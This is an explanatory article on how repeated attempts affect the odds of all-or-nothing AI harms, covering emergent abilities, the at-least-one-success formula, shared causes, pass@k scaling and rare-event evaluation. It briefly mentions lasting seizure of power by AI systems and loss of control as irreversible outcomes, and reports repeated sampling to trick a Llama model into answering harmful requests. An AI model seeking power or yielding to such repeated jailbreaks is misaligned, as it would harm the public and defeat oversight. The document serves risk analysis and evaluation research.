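# Repeated attempts and all-or-nothing AI catastrophes

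## What many attempts do to a yes-or-no outcome

Some of the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) are all-or-nothing. A hacker who has finished nine of the ten steps needed to control a company's network does not yet control it, and a terrorist group with most of a pathogen does not yet have a working one. Each attempt at such an outcome either succeeds or fails.

More capable AI systems raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They also make attempts cheap, because once a program can carry out an attack, its user can run it a thousand times for little more than the price of the computing. Together, these effects determine whether there is a threshold, meaning a narrow range of AI capability over which the chance of catastrophe goes from low to high. Some people conclude that cheap attempts leave no sharp threshold, since even an attacker who usually fails will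 sometimes succeed. Others object that some outcomes cannot be undone, so the first success is decisive.

### Sudden abilities and how researchers score them

The disagreement grew out of a narrower one about language models, the programs that learn to write by predicting text. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extending the trend from smaller models can't predict such an ability, because that trend is flat. This is a safety concern because, if skill at arithmetic can appear without warning, skill at breaking into computers could too.

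Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the chance of getting any one token right, q, improves steadily as models grow, and a task requires an exact answer L tokens long. If errors fall on each token independently, the chance of a fully correct answer is q^L. For a twenty-token answer, a model with q = 0.5 is fully correct about one time in a million. At q = 0.9 the figure is 12%, and at q = 0.99 it is 82%. Plotted against model size, accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply, although nothing in the model changed abruptly. A score with partial credit, such as the number of tokens that need correcting, improves roughly in proportion to q, without a sudden jump.

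The researchers tested four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, which gives a point only for a perfect answer, the larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that credits only the model's top-ranked option. The researchers could also produce apparent emergence in image-reconstruction networks, where nobody had reported any. The error of these networks shrinks smoothly with size, but they appear to learn the task all at once if one counts only the images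 with an error below a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the simplest form of this mechanism, in which a hidden score rises gradually but the yes-or-no result "the score exceeds the cut-off" jumps from 0 to 1.

A test of a hundred problems is too small to distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in a thousand. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, they found that every model in the family got some sums right, even under exact match. The small models did so very rarely, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

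Critics accept much of this but reply that all-or-nothing scoring is often right. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gave the example of a user who asks for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compared a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak pointed out that many real tasks, especially chains of reasoning, need every step right, so the sudden improvement comes from the task as much as from the scoring. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter applied the point to catastrophes, arguing that an AI that can design 90% of a pathogen might harm no one, while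 one that can design all of it might cause harm. If so, the danger could still appear suddenly even though the smooth curve is accurate.

Smooth scores may still be useful as forecasts. A sudden jump in ability is less dangerous if people see it coming, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued about models that learn to hack. Another replied that a change of scale chosen after the fact has not predicted anything. Wei wrote that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it predicted the exact-match score, but that there was no substantial evidence that any did. That evidence has since improved, at least for ordinary benchmarks. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) forecast accuracy on twelve such benchmarks from training compute. The average relative error was below 5% for models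 trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the models used to make the forecast.

The counter-reply to the critics is that, although catastrophes are all-or-nothing, an attacker may get many tries. The sudden jump the critics describe is in the reliability of a single attempt, and an attacker with a thousand attempts doesn't need each one to be reliable. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a LessWrong post that takes the critics' side, notes that chess engines gained a steady 50 rating points a year, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have expected to lose 90% ten years later. That looks like a sudden change in who wins, but if the engine of 2000 won one game in ten (leaving draws aside), it had a 96% chance of winning at least once in thirty games. If a single win were all that counted, the engine would have been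 dangerous a decade before it could win reliably. And before it won one game in ten it presumably won one in a hundred, so its wins would have become more frequent gradually.

### The chance of at least one success

Simple arithmetic shows that both sides of this exchange are partly right. The per-attempt probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt budget, N, is the total number of attempts that all actors and all running copies of AI systems can or will make. The expected number of successes, meaning the average over many replays of the same situation, is N times p. For example, a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each yield one success on average.

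An average of one does not make a success certain. To find the chance of at least one, it is easiest to start from the chance of none. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one failure carries no information about the next once p is known, the chance that two attempts both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. In every other case there is at least one success, so:

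at-least-one probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the formula gives 63%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a language model that gets k tries at one problem. Averaging the resulting probability over a set of problems gives the measure known as pass@k, which climbs more slowly than the formula for any single problem because some problems are much harder than others.

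When p is small, the probability of at least one success is approximately 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. This is because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). The approximation depends on N and p only through their product, Np, which is the expected number of successes. The probability reaches 5% when Np is 0.051 and 95% when Np is 3.0.

When N = 1,000, the at-least-one probability rises from 5% to 95% as p rises from about 0.00005, or one in 20,000, to about 0.003, or one in 330. Over that range, p grows by a factor of 58. That factor is 3.0 divided by 0.051, which does not involve N. The exact formula gives the following values.

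| Attempts (N) | p at which the chance of at least one success is 5% | p at which it is 95% | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.26 | 51 |
| 100 | 0.00051 | 0.030 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.000051 | 0.0030 | 58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000051 | 0.0000030 | 58 |

Going from one attempt to a hundred somewhat widens the range of p over which the chance of at least one success climbs from 5% to 95%. The top of that range is 19 times the bottom with one attempt and 58 times the bottom with a hundred. Beyond that, more attempts move the range to lower values of p but barely change the ratio, since a thousand times as many attempts lower both ends about a thousandfold. Measured in percentage points, the range shrinks from 90 with one attempt to about 0.3 with a thousand. Many attempts therefore don't turn a sharp rise in the chance of at least one success into a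 gradual one, though this is partly true of the number of successes.

Whether a factor of 58 is narrow depends on how steeply p rises with capability. If each new generation of models multiplied p by ten, the at-least-one probability would rise from 5% to 95% in less than two generations, and a thousand times as many attempts would bring that rise forward by three generations. If each generation only doubled p, the rise would take about six. Because N and p enter as a product, growth in the number of attempts has the same effect as proportional growth in p. Running the same model 58 times as often, with no improvement in its skill, would therefore also raise the probability from 5% to 95%.

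Most real attacks call for both formulas, q^L for a task that needs every step to succeed and 1 − (1 − p)^N for an outcome that needs only one success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a model of cyberattacks. An intrusion goes through phases that must all succeed, which engineers call an AND-gate, so the model multiplies the phase probabilities, each conditional on success in the earlier phases. The initial entry is an OR-gate because either a deceptive email or a software flaw is enough, so the model computes its probability as 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln), the at-least-one formula for two routes with unequal chances.

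In a hypothetical attack with ten equally hard steps, the chance that a single attempt succeeds rises from 5% to 95% as the reliability of each step rises from 74% to 99.5%. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises by the same amount as the reliability of each step goes from 37% to 56%. An attacker with a 50% chance at each step completes all ten only about once in a thousand tries, and would look incompetent to anyone who watched a few of them. Yet this attacker has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries. The critics are therefore right that a cliff remains, but it comes, as the counter-reply says, at a level of skill where a single run still looks hopeless.

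The example assumes that every attempt starts afresh and that the defender learns nothing from the failures. It also gives every attempt the same p, which is rarely realistic for a population of attackers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes harmful outcomes as gates whose height depends on the actor, because a state laboratory already has most of what it needs and a novice has little. When the chances differ, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is one minus the product of the separate chances of failure. If 990 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of success and ten experts each have a 1% chance, that probability is just under 10%, and the novices contribute about a tenth of one percentage point of it. Even when there are many attackers, a few of them may therefore account for nearly all of the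 risk.

### Separate draws and shared causes

The formula depends most on the assumption that attempts are independent, which is also the easiest assumption to get wrong. Suppose an expert gives an attack a 1% chance of succeeding on a single try. The expert may mean that each try has an independent 1% chance, as when an attacker must guess a code and one code in a hundred works on each target. Or the expert may be 99% sure that the method does not work at all, say because it relies on a software flaw that probably does not exist. For a single attempt, the chance of success is 1% in both cases.

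If each of 300 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If there is instead a 1% chance that the method works, and it works either every time or never, the chance after 300 attempts is still 1%. Whether the flaw exists is a shared cause, meaning a fact common to all the attempts that makes them succeed or fail together. Mixed cases lie in between. For example, a method might have a 10% chance of being sound and, if sound, succeed on one try in ten.

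| What lies behind a 1% chance on one try | Expected successes in 300 tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Every try is a separate 1% draw | 3 | 95% |
| 10% chance that the method is sound; if so, each try succeeds with a chance of 10% | 3 | 10% |
| 1% chance that the method is sound; if so, every try succeeds | 3 | 1% |

The expected number of successes is N times p in all three rows, because expected values add up whether or not the attempts share a cause. The rows differ in how the successes cluster. In the bottom row there are almost always none, but in one case out of a hundred there are 300.

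The probability of at least one success in N attempts can never exceed N times p, whether or not the attempts are independent, because N times p is the average number of successes and every case with a success adds at least one to that count. If all attempts share the same p but its value is uncertain, putting the average p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N overstates the chance of at least one success. The formula's curve bends downwards, so a p above the average raises the chance by less than a p equally far below the average lowers it. With 300 attempts and an average p of 1%, the formula gives 95%. If the uncertain p is the only link between attempts, that figure is an upper limit, and the true chance could be anywhere from 1% to 95%.

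Past failures are also informative in only one of the two cases. If each try is known to be a separate 1% draw, the next try is as dangerous as the first, however many have failed. In the table's mixed case, 22 failures in a row cut the chance that the method is sound from 10% to about 1%. A record of failed attacks is reassuring only to the extent that they failed for a shared reason, which may not apply to a new method or a new model.

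There is reason to expect AI attempts in particular to share causes, since many may come from copies of one model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks of the same design from different random seeds, which are numbers that determine things like a network's starting weights. Performance could fall into two clusters, one of networks that had a breakthrough and one of networks that did not. This happened on synthetic tasks that require longer outputs than the training examples, on multiple-choice questions and on grammar. A gradual shift in the odds of landing in the better cluster could then look like a jump in any one series of models. The clusters also appeared under continuous measures of error, so they are not just a result of how performance was scored.

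If one training run in a hundred would produce a certain skill, three hundred separately trained models would almost surely include one that has it. Three hundred copies of a single model would either all have the skill or all lack it, apart from differences caused by the random choice of words in each run. A million runs of one system can therefore be much less likely to produce a success than a million independent attempts. This also makes the bad case worse, because if one copy has the skill, all the others do too.

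### Harm that accumulates and harm that nobody can repair

How much repeated attempts matter depends on what a success does. Some harm is additive, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of successes and people can repair it between successes. Fraud and most data thefts cause this kind of harm. The natural summary of additive harm is the expected number of successes times the harm of each, which is what risk analysts compute. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through all its stages, and the damage per success. They then run simulations over the uncertainty in each figure. Anterola and colleagues use the same product, with N as the yearly number of attack attempts, and add it up over the kinds of attack.

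In this setting, making many attempts does remove the threshold. A million independent attempts with p = 0.0001 produce about 100 successes, usually give or take 10 or 20. If p doubles, the count doubles, so losses grow with p rather than suddenly appearing at some value of it. Societies already live with a good deal of this kind of harm. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world roughly $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and ask how much AI adds to it.

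California's SB-53, however, defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage above one billion dollars, and Anterola and colleagues note that it counts the damage from a single incident, whereas their own baseline is a yearly total. Two thousand thefts of a million dollars each would total two billion dollars, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The yearly total can thus grow smoothly past the legal threshold without any one incident reaching it.

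An irreversible outcome is one after which no correction or further try is possible. Human extinction is the clearest case, and a lasting seizure of power by AI systems would be another. For these outcomes, the product N times p is misleading when it is large, because it counts successes that can no longer occur after the first. With a thousand attempts and p = 0.003, it gives three catastrophes, but only one can occur. When the product is small, it is close to the probability of at least one catastrophe. With a thousand attempts and p = 0.00005, the product is 0.05 and the probability is 4.9%. An analyst can therefore use the product to approximate the probability of an irreversible event as long as the product is well below one and the attempts are close to independent.

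When the attempts share a cause, the average number of successes is a poor stand-in for the chance of at least one. Each of the three situations in the table of 300 attempts has an expected three successes. If a success costs a million dollars and the victims recover, the average bill is three million dollars in each situation, and an insurer with large reserves might hardly care which one it faced. If a success ends civilisation, the chance of that happening ranges from 1% to 95% across the three. Murray and colleagues intend their method to serve for loss of control over AI systems as well as for cybercrime. For losses of control that nobody could reverse, the right figure to report is the chance of at least one event rather than the average number.

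If p stays fixed above zero and independent attempts never stop, the probability of at least one success approaches certainty, however small p is. Survival then requires that the attempts end or that p keeps falling. Failed attempts can help lower p by giving defenders warning. Suppose p starts at 1% and defenders learn enough from each failure to halve it. The chances of success on successive attempts are then at most 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2%, even over an endless series. Defenders against fraud also learn from successful attempts, but defenders against an irreversible outcome can learn only from failed ones. How much they can learn that way is part of the dispute over "critical tries", the term that *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* and related writings use for attempts whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

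The same type of attack can cause either kind of harm. A company that loses control of its network can usually rebuild it from backups, so the damage from network takeovers usually adds up as it does with thefts. Three hundred takeovers spread over a year would keep repair crews busy. If one flaw opened all 300 networks on the same night, and some of them ran hospitals or power stations, the crews might not get there in time, and the damage could be many times the sum of 300 separate cases. A shared cause is the most plausible way for this to happen, and the need for one also makes it unlikely.

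## Programming and mathematics problems tried thousands of times

The cleanest measurements of repeated attempts come from programming and mathematics, where a failed attempt does no harm, a computer can often check the answer, and researchers can try one problem ten thousand times and count the successes. These counts also show that the probability of success per attempt differs enormously from one problem to the next, which arithmetic with a single p leaves out. Nobody knows this probability for a new problem.

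### From a budget of trials to pass@k

The measure now called pass@k began as the success rate of a search limited to a fixed number of trials. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary words, into C++ code. The system proposed up to 100 translations of each line, then tried combinations of them, starting with the most probable, until a program passed the tests available to it. The researchers measured its "success rate at B", the share of tasks for which it found an acceptable program within B trials. Using only the most probable translation of every line succeeded on about 25% of tasks, while a search of 100 trials succeeded on 44.7%. The trials were not independent, because the system never repeated a combination and used error messages to avoid lines that had already failed.

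In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues applied the idea to independent attempts by a language model. They wrote 164 small programming problems, each with several automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed all its tests. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

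Codex's chance of success per attempt varied widely between problems. If it had been 28.8% for every problem, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. The chance was 90% for a function that adds one to each number in a list, 17% for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for one that unscrambles a text whose letters had been rotated in groups of three. Ten attempts almost always solve the first problem, and they solve the second 84% of the time and the third 5%. The average over the three rises from 36% with one attempt to 63% with ten and 80% with a hundred. If all three had a 36% chance per attempt, the average would be 99% after ten.

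To measure pass@k, one could make k attempts at each problem and note whether any passed, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the successes, c, and computed for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. For example, if one of four attempts succeeds and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so the estimate is 50%. The score for the whole test is the average of these estimates over the problems.

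Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate straight into the at-least-one formula gives a biased estimate. Here the observed rate is one in four, so the formula gives 1 − 0.75² = 44%. For example, if p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 75%. With two attempts, the formula gives 0%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether none, one or both succeed, and these results average 62.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The counting method gives 0% if both attempts fail and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct 75%.

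The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly a language model picks its words. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. At a low temperature the model gives much the same answer every time, which pushes p on each problem towards 0 or 1. A higher temperature makes a single attempt less reliable but gives the model a chance of solving problems where its most likely answer is wrong.

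### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Three years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took the method much further in *Large Language Monkeys*, giving models up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem, or 250 where each attempt was a long session of editing real software.

| Model | Test | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (faults in real software) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
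| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

These models are now well out of date, but the first row was striking in 2024 because the best system at the time solved 43% of the same software faults in one attempt. Several attempts by a weak model could also be cheaper than one by a strong model. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in total, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

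More attempts did not always make up for less skill. With the same amount of computing, a small Llama model beat one nearly nine times its size on three tests, but the large model almost always did better on CodeContests. Within a family of models, the curves of problems solved against attempts (on a logarithmic scale) had similar shapes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts to match a better one, much as a lower p requires a higher N to give the same result in the at-least-one formula.

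### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues also noticed that the negative logarithm of pass@k often follows a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. Under the law, each doubling of the attempts then shrinks that share by about the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted an exponent b on 128 MATH problems and got 0.37 for the largest Pythia model and 0.19 for the smallest. Halving the negative logarithm takes 6.5 times as many attempts with b = 0.37 and about 36 times as many with b = 0.19.

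This is puzzling, because the chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance of failing every time shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt, which is far faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential decline on every individual problem, and the slow decline only in the average over problems.

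The explanation lies in the mix of difficulties. Let f(p) be the density of problems at each value of p. Averaging the chance of failure over that mix gives the share of problems left unsolved:

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

After k attempts, a model has solved nearly every problem whose p, the chance of solving it in one attempt, is well above 1/k, and few of those whose p is well below 1/k. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. After a thousand attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a p below one in a thousand, and the next thousand attempts solve few of them.

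A standard family of curves, the Beta distributions, makes the integral easy to solve. A Beta distribution has the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β set its shape and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^k merely raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1. The integral is then another constant of the same kind:

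1 − pass@k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For large k, the ratio Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k) approaches k^(−α), so the unsolved share falls as a power law with exponent α. The other parameter, β, affects only the constant that multiplies k^(−α).

If all values of p are equally common (α = β = 1), the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). Each attempt can be treated as drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with a success if the number is below p. Since p is also a random number between 0 and 1, all k attempts fail only when p is the smallest of k + 1 random numbers. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/(k + 1).

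The table compares three mixes in which a single attempt solves half of the problems on average.

| Attempts (k) | Unsolved if every p is 0.5 | Unsolved if all values of p are equally common | Unsolved if values near 0 and 1 are most common (α = β = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

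Distributions other than the Beta can also produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears at large k if f(p) behaves like a constant times p^(b−1) close to p = 0. Under mild conditions the converse also holds. When b is below 1, as in the fits for Pythia, the density rises without limit towards p = 0, so the test contains many nearly hopeless problems. If every problem's p is at least some minimum above zero, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. Something like this happened when researchers repeatedly tried to trick one small Llama model into answering harmful requests. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, and the power law seen in other models did not appear.

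Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such mixes are common partly because test designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers prefer to write about tidy power laws. An exponent measured on school mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how difficulty varies in other tasks, such as breaking into computer networks.

However, pass@k rises much more gradually when problems vary widely in difficulty. Under the power law, raising it from 5% to 95% takes 58^(1/b) times as many attempts, compared with 58 times for a single known p. For b = 0.37, that factor is about 60,000. The fit for the largest Pythia model implies 5% after two or three attempts and 95% only after some 140,000, well beyond the 10,000 that Brown and colleagues ran. The average rises gradually even though each problem in the mix keeps its own narrow range.

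### Forecasting many attempts from a few

The counting method needs at least k attempts at every problem, which takes a lot of compute when k is large. A common alternative is to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this works badly. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the pattern at small k may differ from the pattern at large k. Some of the resulting forecasts of pass@k exceeded 100%.

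Kazdan and colleagues instead find the Beta distribution that makes the observed numbers of successes most probable, and compute the integral for the k they want. They also make most of their attempts on the problems with the fewest successes so far, because an easy problem will almost certainly be solved within a thousand attempts whether its p is 0.25 or 0.75. They tested the method on programming, mathematics and harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the truth. With a budget of one to a hundred attempts per problem, they forecast pass@k for up to a thousand attempts more accurately than earlier methods did.

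In a simulation with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total, the new method's forecast for k = 1,000 was typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. An older method that divided the attempts evenly was off by about 17 points. The simulation favoured the new method because the problems' difficulties came from a Beta distribution, as the method assumes.

The method is weaker when some problems are impossible. Suppose a model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of half the problems and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@k can never exceed 50%, but every Beta distribution implies that enough attempts will solve everything. With few attempts, a hard problem and an impossible one look the same, so the forecast comes out too high. Kazdan and colleagues also could not test their forecasts for values of p below about one in 10,000, and they say the leading AI companies need forecasts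 for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

### One task with an unknown chance of success

An open mathematical conjecture, or an attack that would succeed only once, is a single case with an unknown p, not one of 128 similar problems. The same integral still applies if f(p) represents how plausible each value of p is rather than how common.

Failures then lower the estimate of p. If the initial belief is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, then m failures change the second parameter to β + m, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + m). Someone who starts out thinking all values of p equally plausible gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. That chance falls to 10% after eight failures and to 1% after 98.

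Extra attempts therefore bring diminishing returns. For this person, after a hundred failures, another hundred attempts have about a 50% chance of producing a success. After ten thousand failures, it takes another ten thousand attempts to reach the same chance. With α = 0.37, doubling the attempts gives only about a 23% chance.

On a test with many problems, a pass@k of 90% means that the model solves about nine problems in ten within k attempts. On a single task, 90% is a degree of belief that the model will succeed within k attempts, when its chance of success per attempt, p, may be high or far too low. This forecast can rise gradually over a huge range of attempts, even though the true p implies a sharp rise over a narrow range, because the location of that narrow range is unknown.

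Anyone with many targets to choose from can avoid much of the slowdown. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among a large pool of problems. One is to keep trying each problem until it is solved. If the power law's exponent α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed per problem is infinite, and the number of solved problems grows only as the total number of attempts to the power α. With α = 0.37, doubling the attempts solves 29% more problems. The other way is to move on after every failure and come back later. The number of solved problems then grows in proportion to the number of attempts as long as untried problems remain, and Meir and colleagues proved that no other schedule of independent attempts does better. A fraudster can move on to the next victim in this way, but someone who wants one particular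 outcome has to keep working on the same problem.

### Problems out of reach and successes that go unnoticed

All this assumes that p is above zero. In principle it nearly always is, because a language model assigns some tiny probability to every possible text. But p may be too small for any practical number of attempts to help, and common settings that exclude unlikely words can make it exactly zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved a CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suggest this is probably because the models' training included less code. A model may also appear to fail because the test is wrong. The larger Llama model solved all but one of 128 grade-school mathematics problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to the remaining problem was incorrect.

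Training can also change which problems a model can solve. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. A common worry is that this raises pass@1 but narrows the variety of answers, which lowers pass@k at large k. For example, a model with a 90% chance of solving each problem in half of a test, and no chance on the rest, has a pass@1 of 45% but never solves more than half of the test. A model with a 10% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of only 10% but solves nearly all of them within a hundred attempts.

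Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems and varied how strongly the training encouraged right answers and discouraged wrong ones. Encouraging right answers too strongly quickly made the models' output less varied. Discouraging wrong ones too strongly raised pass@1 quickly, but pass@100 later fell. A schedule that adjusted the balance during training gave the best combination of accuracy and variety. This kind of training can therefore narrow the range of a model's answers, but developers can reduce that risk. The experiments mainly compare training methods, so they do not settle whether a trained model would fall behind the same model without this training after ten thousand attempts.

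Extra attempts also help much less if nobody can tell which one succeeded. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, an improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When the researchers used the automatic tests to pick the best of a hundred attempts, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain was lost.

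Brown and colleagues found an even wider gap on MATH, where no program checks the reasoning. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced the right answer at least once for 98.4% of the problems. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answer by majority vote and by using a second model trained to score answers. The best of these methods got 40.5% of the problems right with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000. A majority vote is bound to miss a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

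Checkers also make mistakes. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues examined came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Accepting wrong solutions does more damage as the number of attempts grows. If one attempt in 10,000 is right and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, then 10,000 attempts yield about a hundred false successes for each true one. An intruder on a computer network seldom has this problem, because trying a password shows whether it works.

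### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Programs that verify every logical step of a proof give mathematicians a nearly ideal checker. Kazdan and colleagues' example of a rare success worth predicting was an AI system solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven problems with a prize of a million dollars each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a flow under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

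If all the agents worked the whole time, the run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent. The run is not enough to work out p, because agents working on the same problem can share ideas and partial results, so 10,000 agents may not amount to 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI also did not need a high p, because failed attempts wasted only computing time, one correct proof was enough, and no later failure could undo it.

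## Success rates too small for ordinary tests, and how they grow with the model

An attacker who can make a million attempts may succeed at a task that a model manages only once in a million. Ordinary tests are too small to detect such a rate. The per-attempt probability p might rise gradually with every new model, or it might stay at zero and then jump, and ordinary test scores would look the same in both cases. If it rises gradually, people have a chance to measure the danger before it arrives.

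### Sampling until a success appears

Hu, Liu and colleagues measured these tiny rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a question until r answers have passed an automatic check. The estimate of p is r divided by K, the total number of answers, so if r is 1 and the first success comes on the 20,000th answer, the estimate is 0.00005. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped trying a question after 100,000 answers, or 10,000 for programming problems.

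The cap limits what the method can rule out. If p is 0.000003, an attacker with a million independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding, but a test of 100,000 answers finds no success about three times in four. Stopping at a success also biases the estimate upwards, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. If p is 0.001 and r is 1, the estimate averages 0.0069. With r = 2, it averages about twice the true value. Dividing r − 1 by K − 1 instead would remove that bias.

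Lucky guesses are another problem at such low rates. In one task, Emoji Movie, the model has to name the film that a row of emojis describes, and an answer counted as correct if the title appeared anywhere in the output. Some titles are common words, such as "It", and small models produced them by chance about as often as large ones. Hu and colleagues dropped nine of the 50 questions for this reason. They also avoided multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options gives a 25% success rate.

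For the main experiment they trained two series of models of similar design, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They expected p to follow a simple law. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, and the average negative logarithm of a token's chance (the "loss" that training reduces) is known to fall as a power of model size, S. If one correct answer dominates, all its tokens improve at the same rate and a large enough model would always get it right, then:

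p ≈ exp(−c × S^(−α))

Here c is larger for harder tasks, and α sets how fast the model improves with size. The law describes models that draw each word at random from all the possibilities. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives a similar curve for settings that keep only the top-ranked words.

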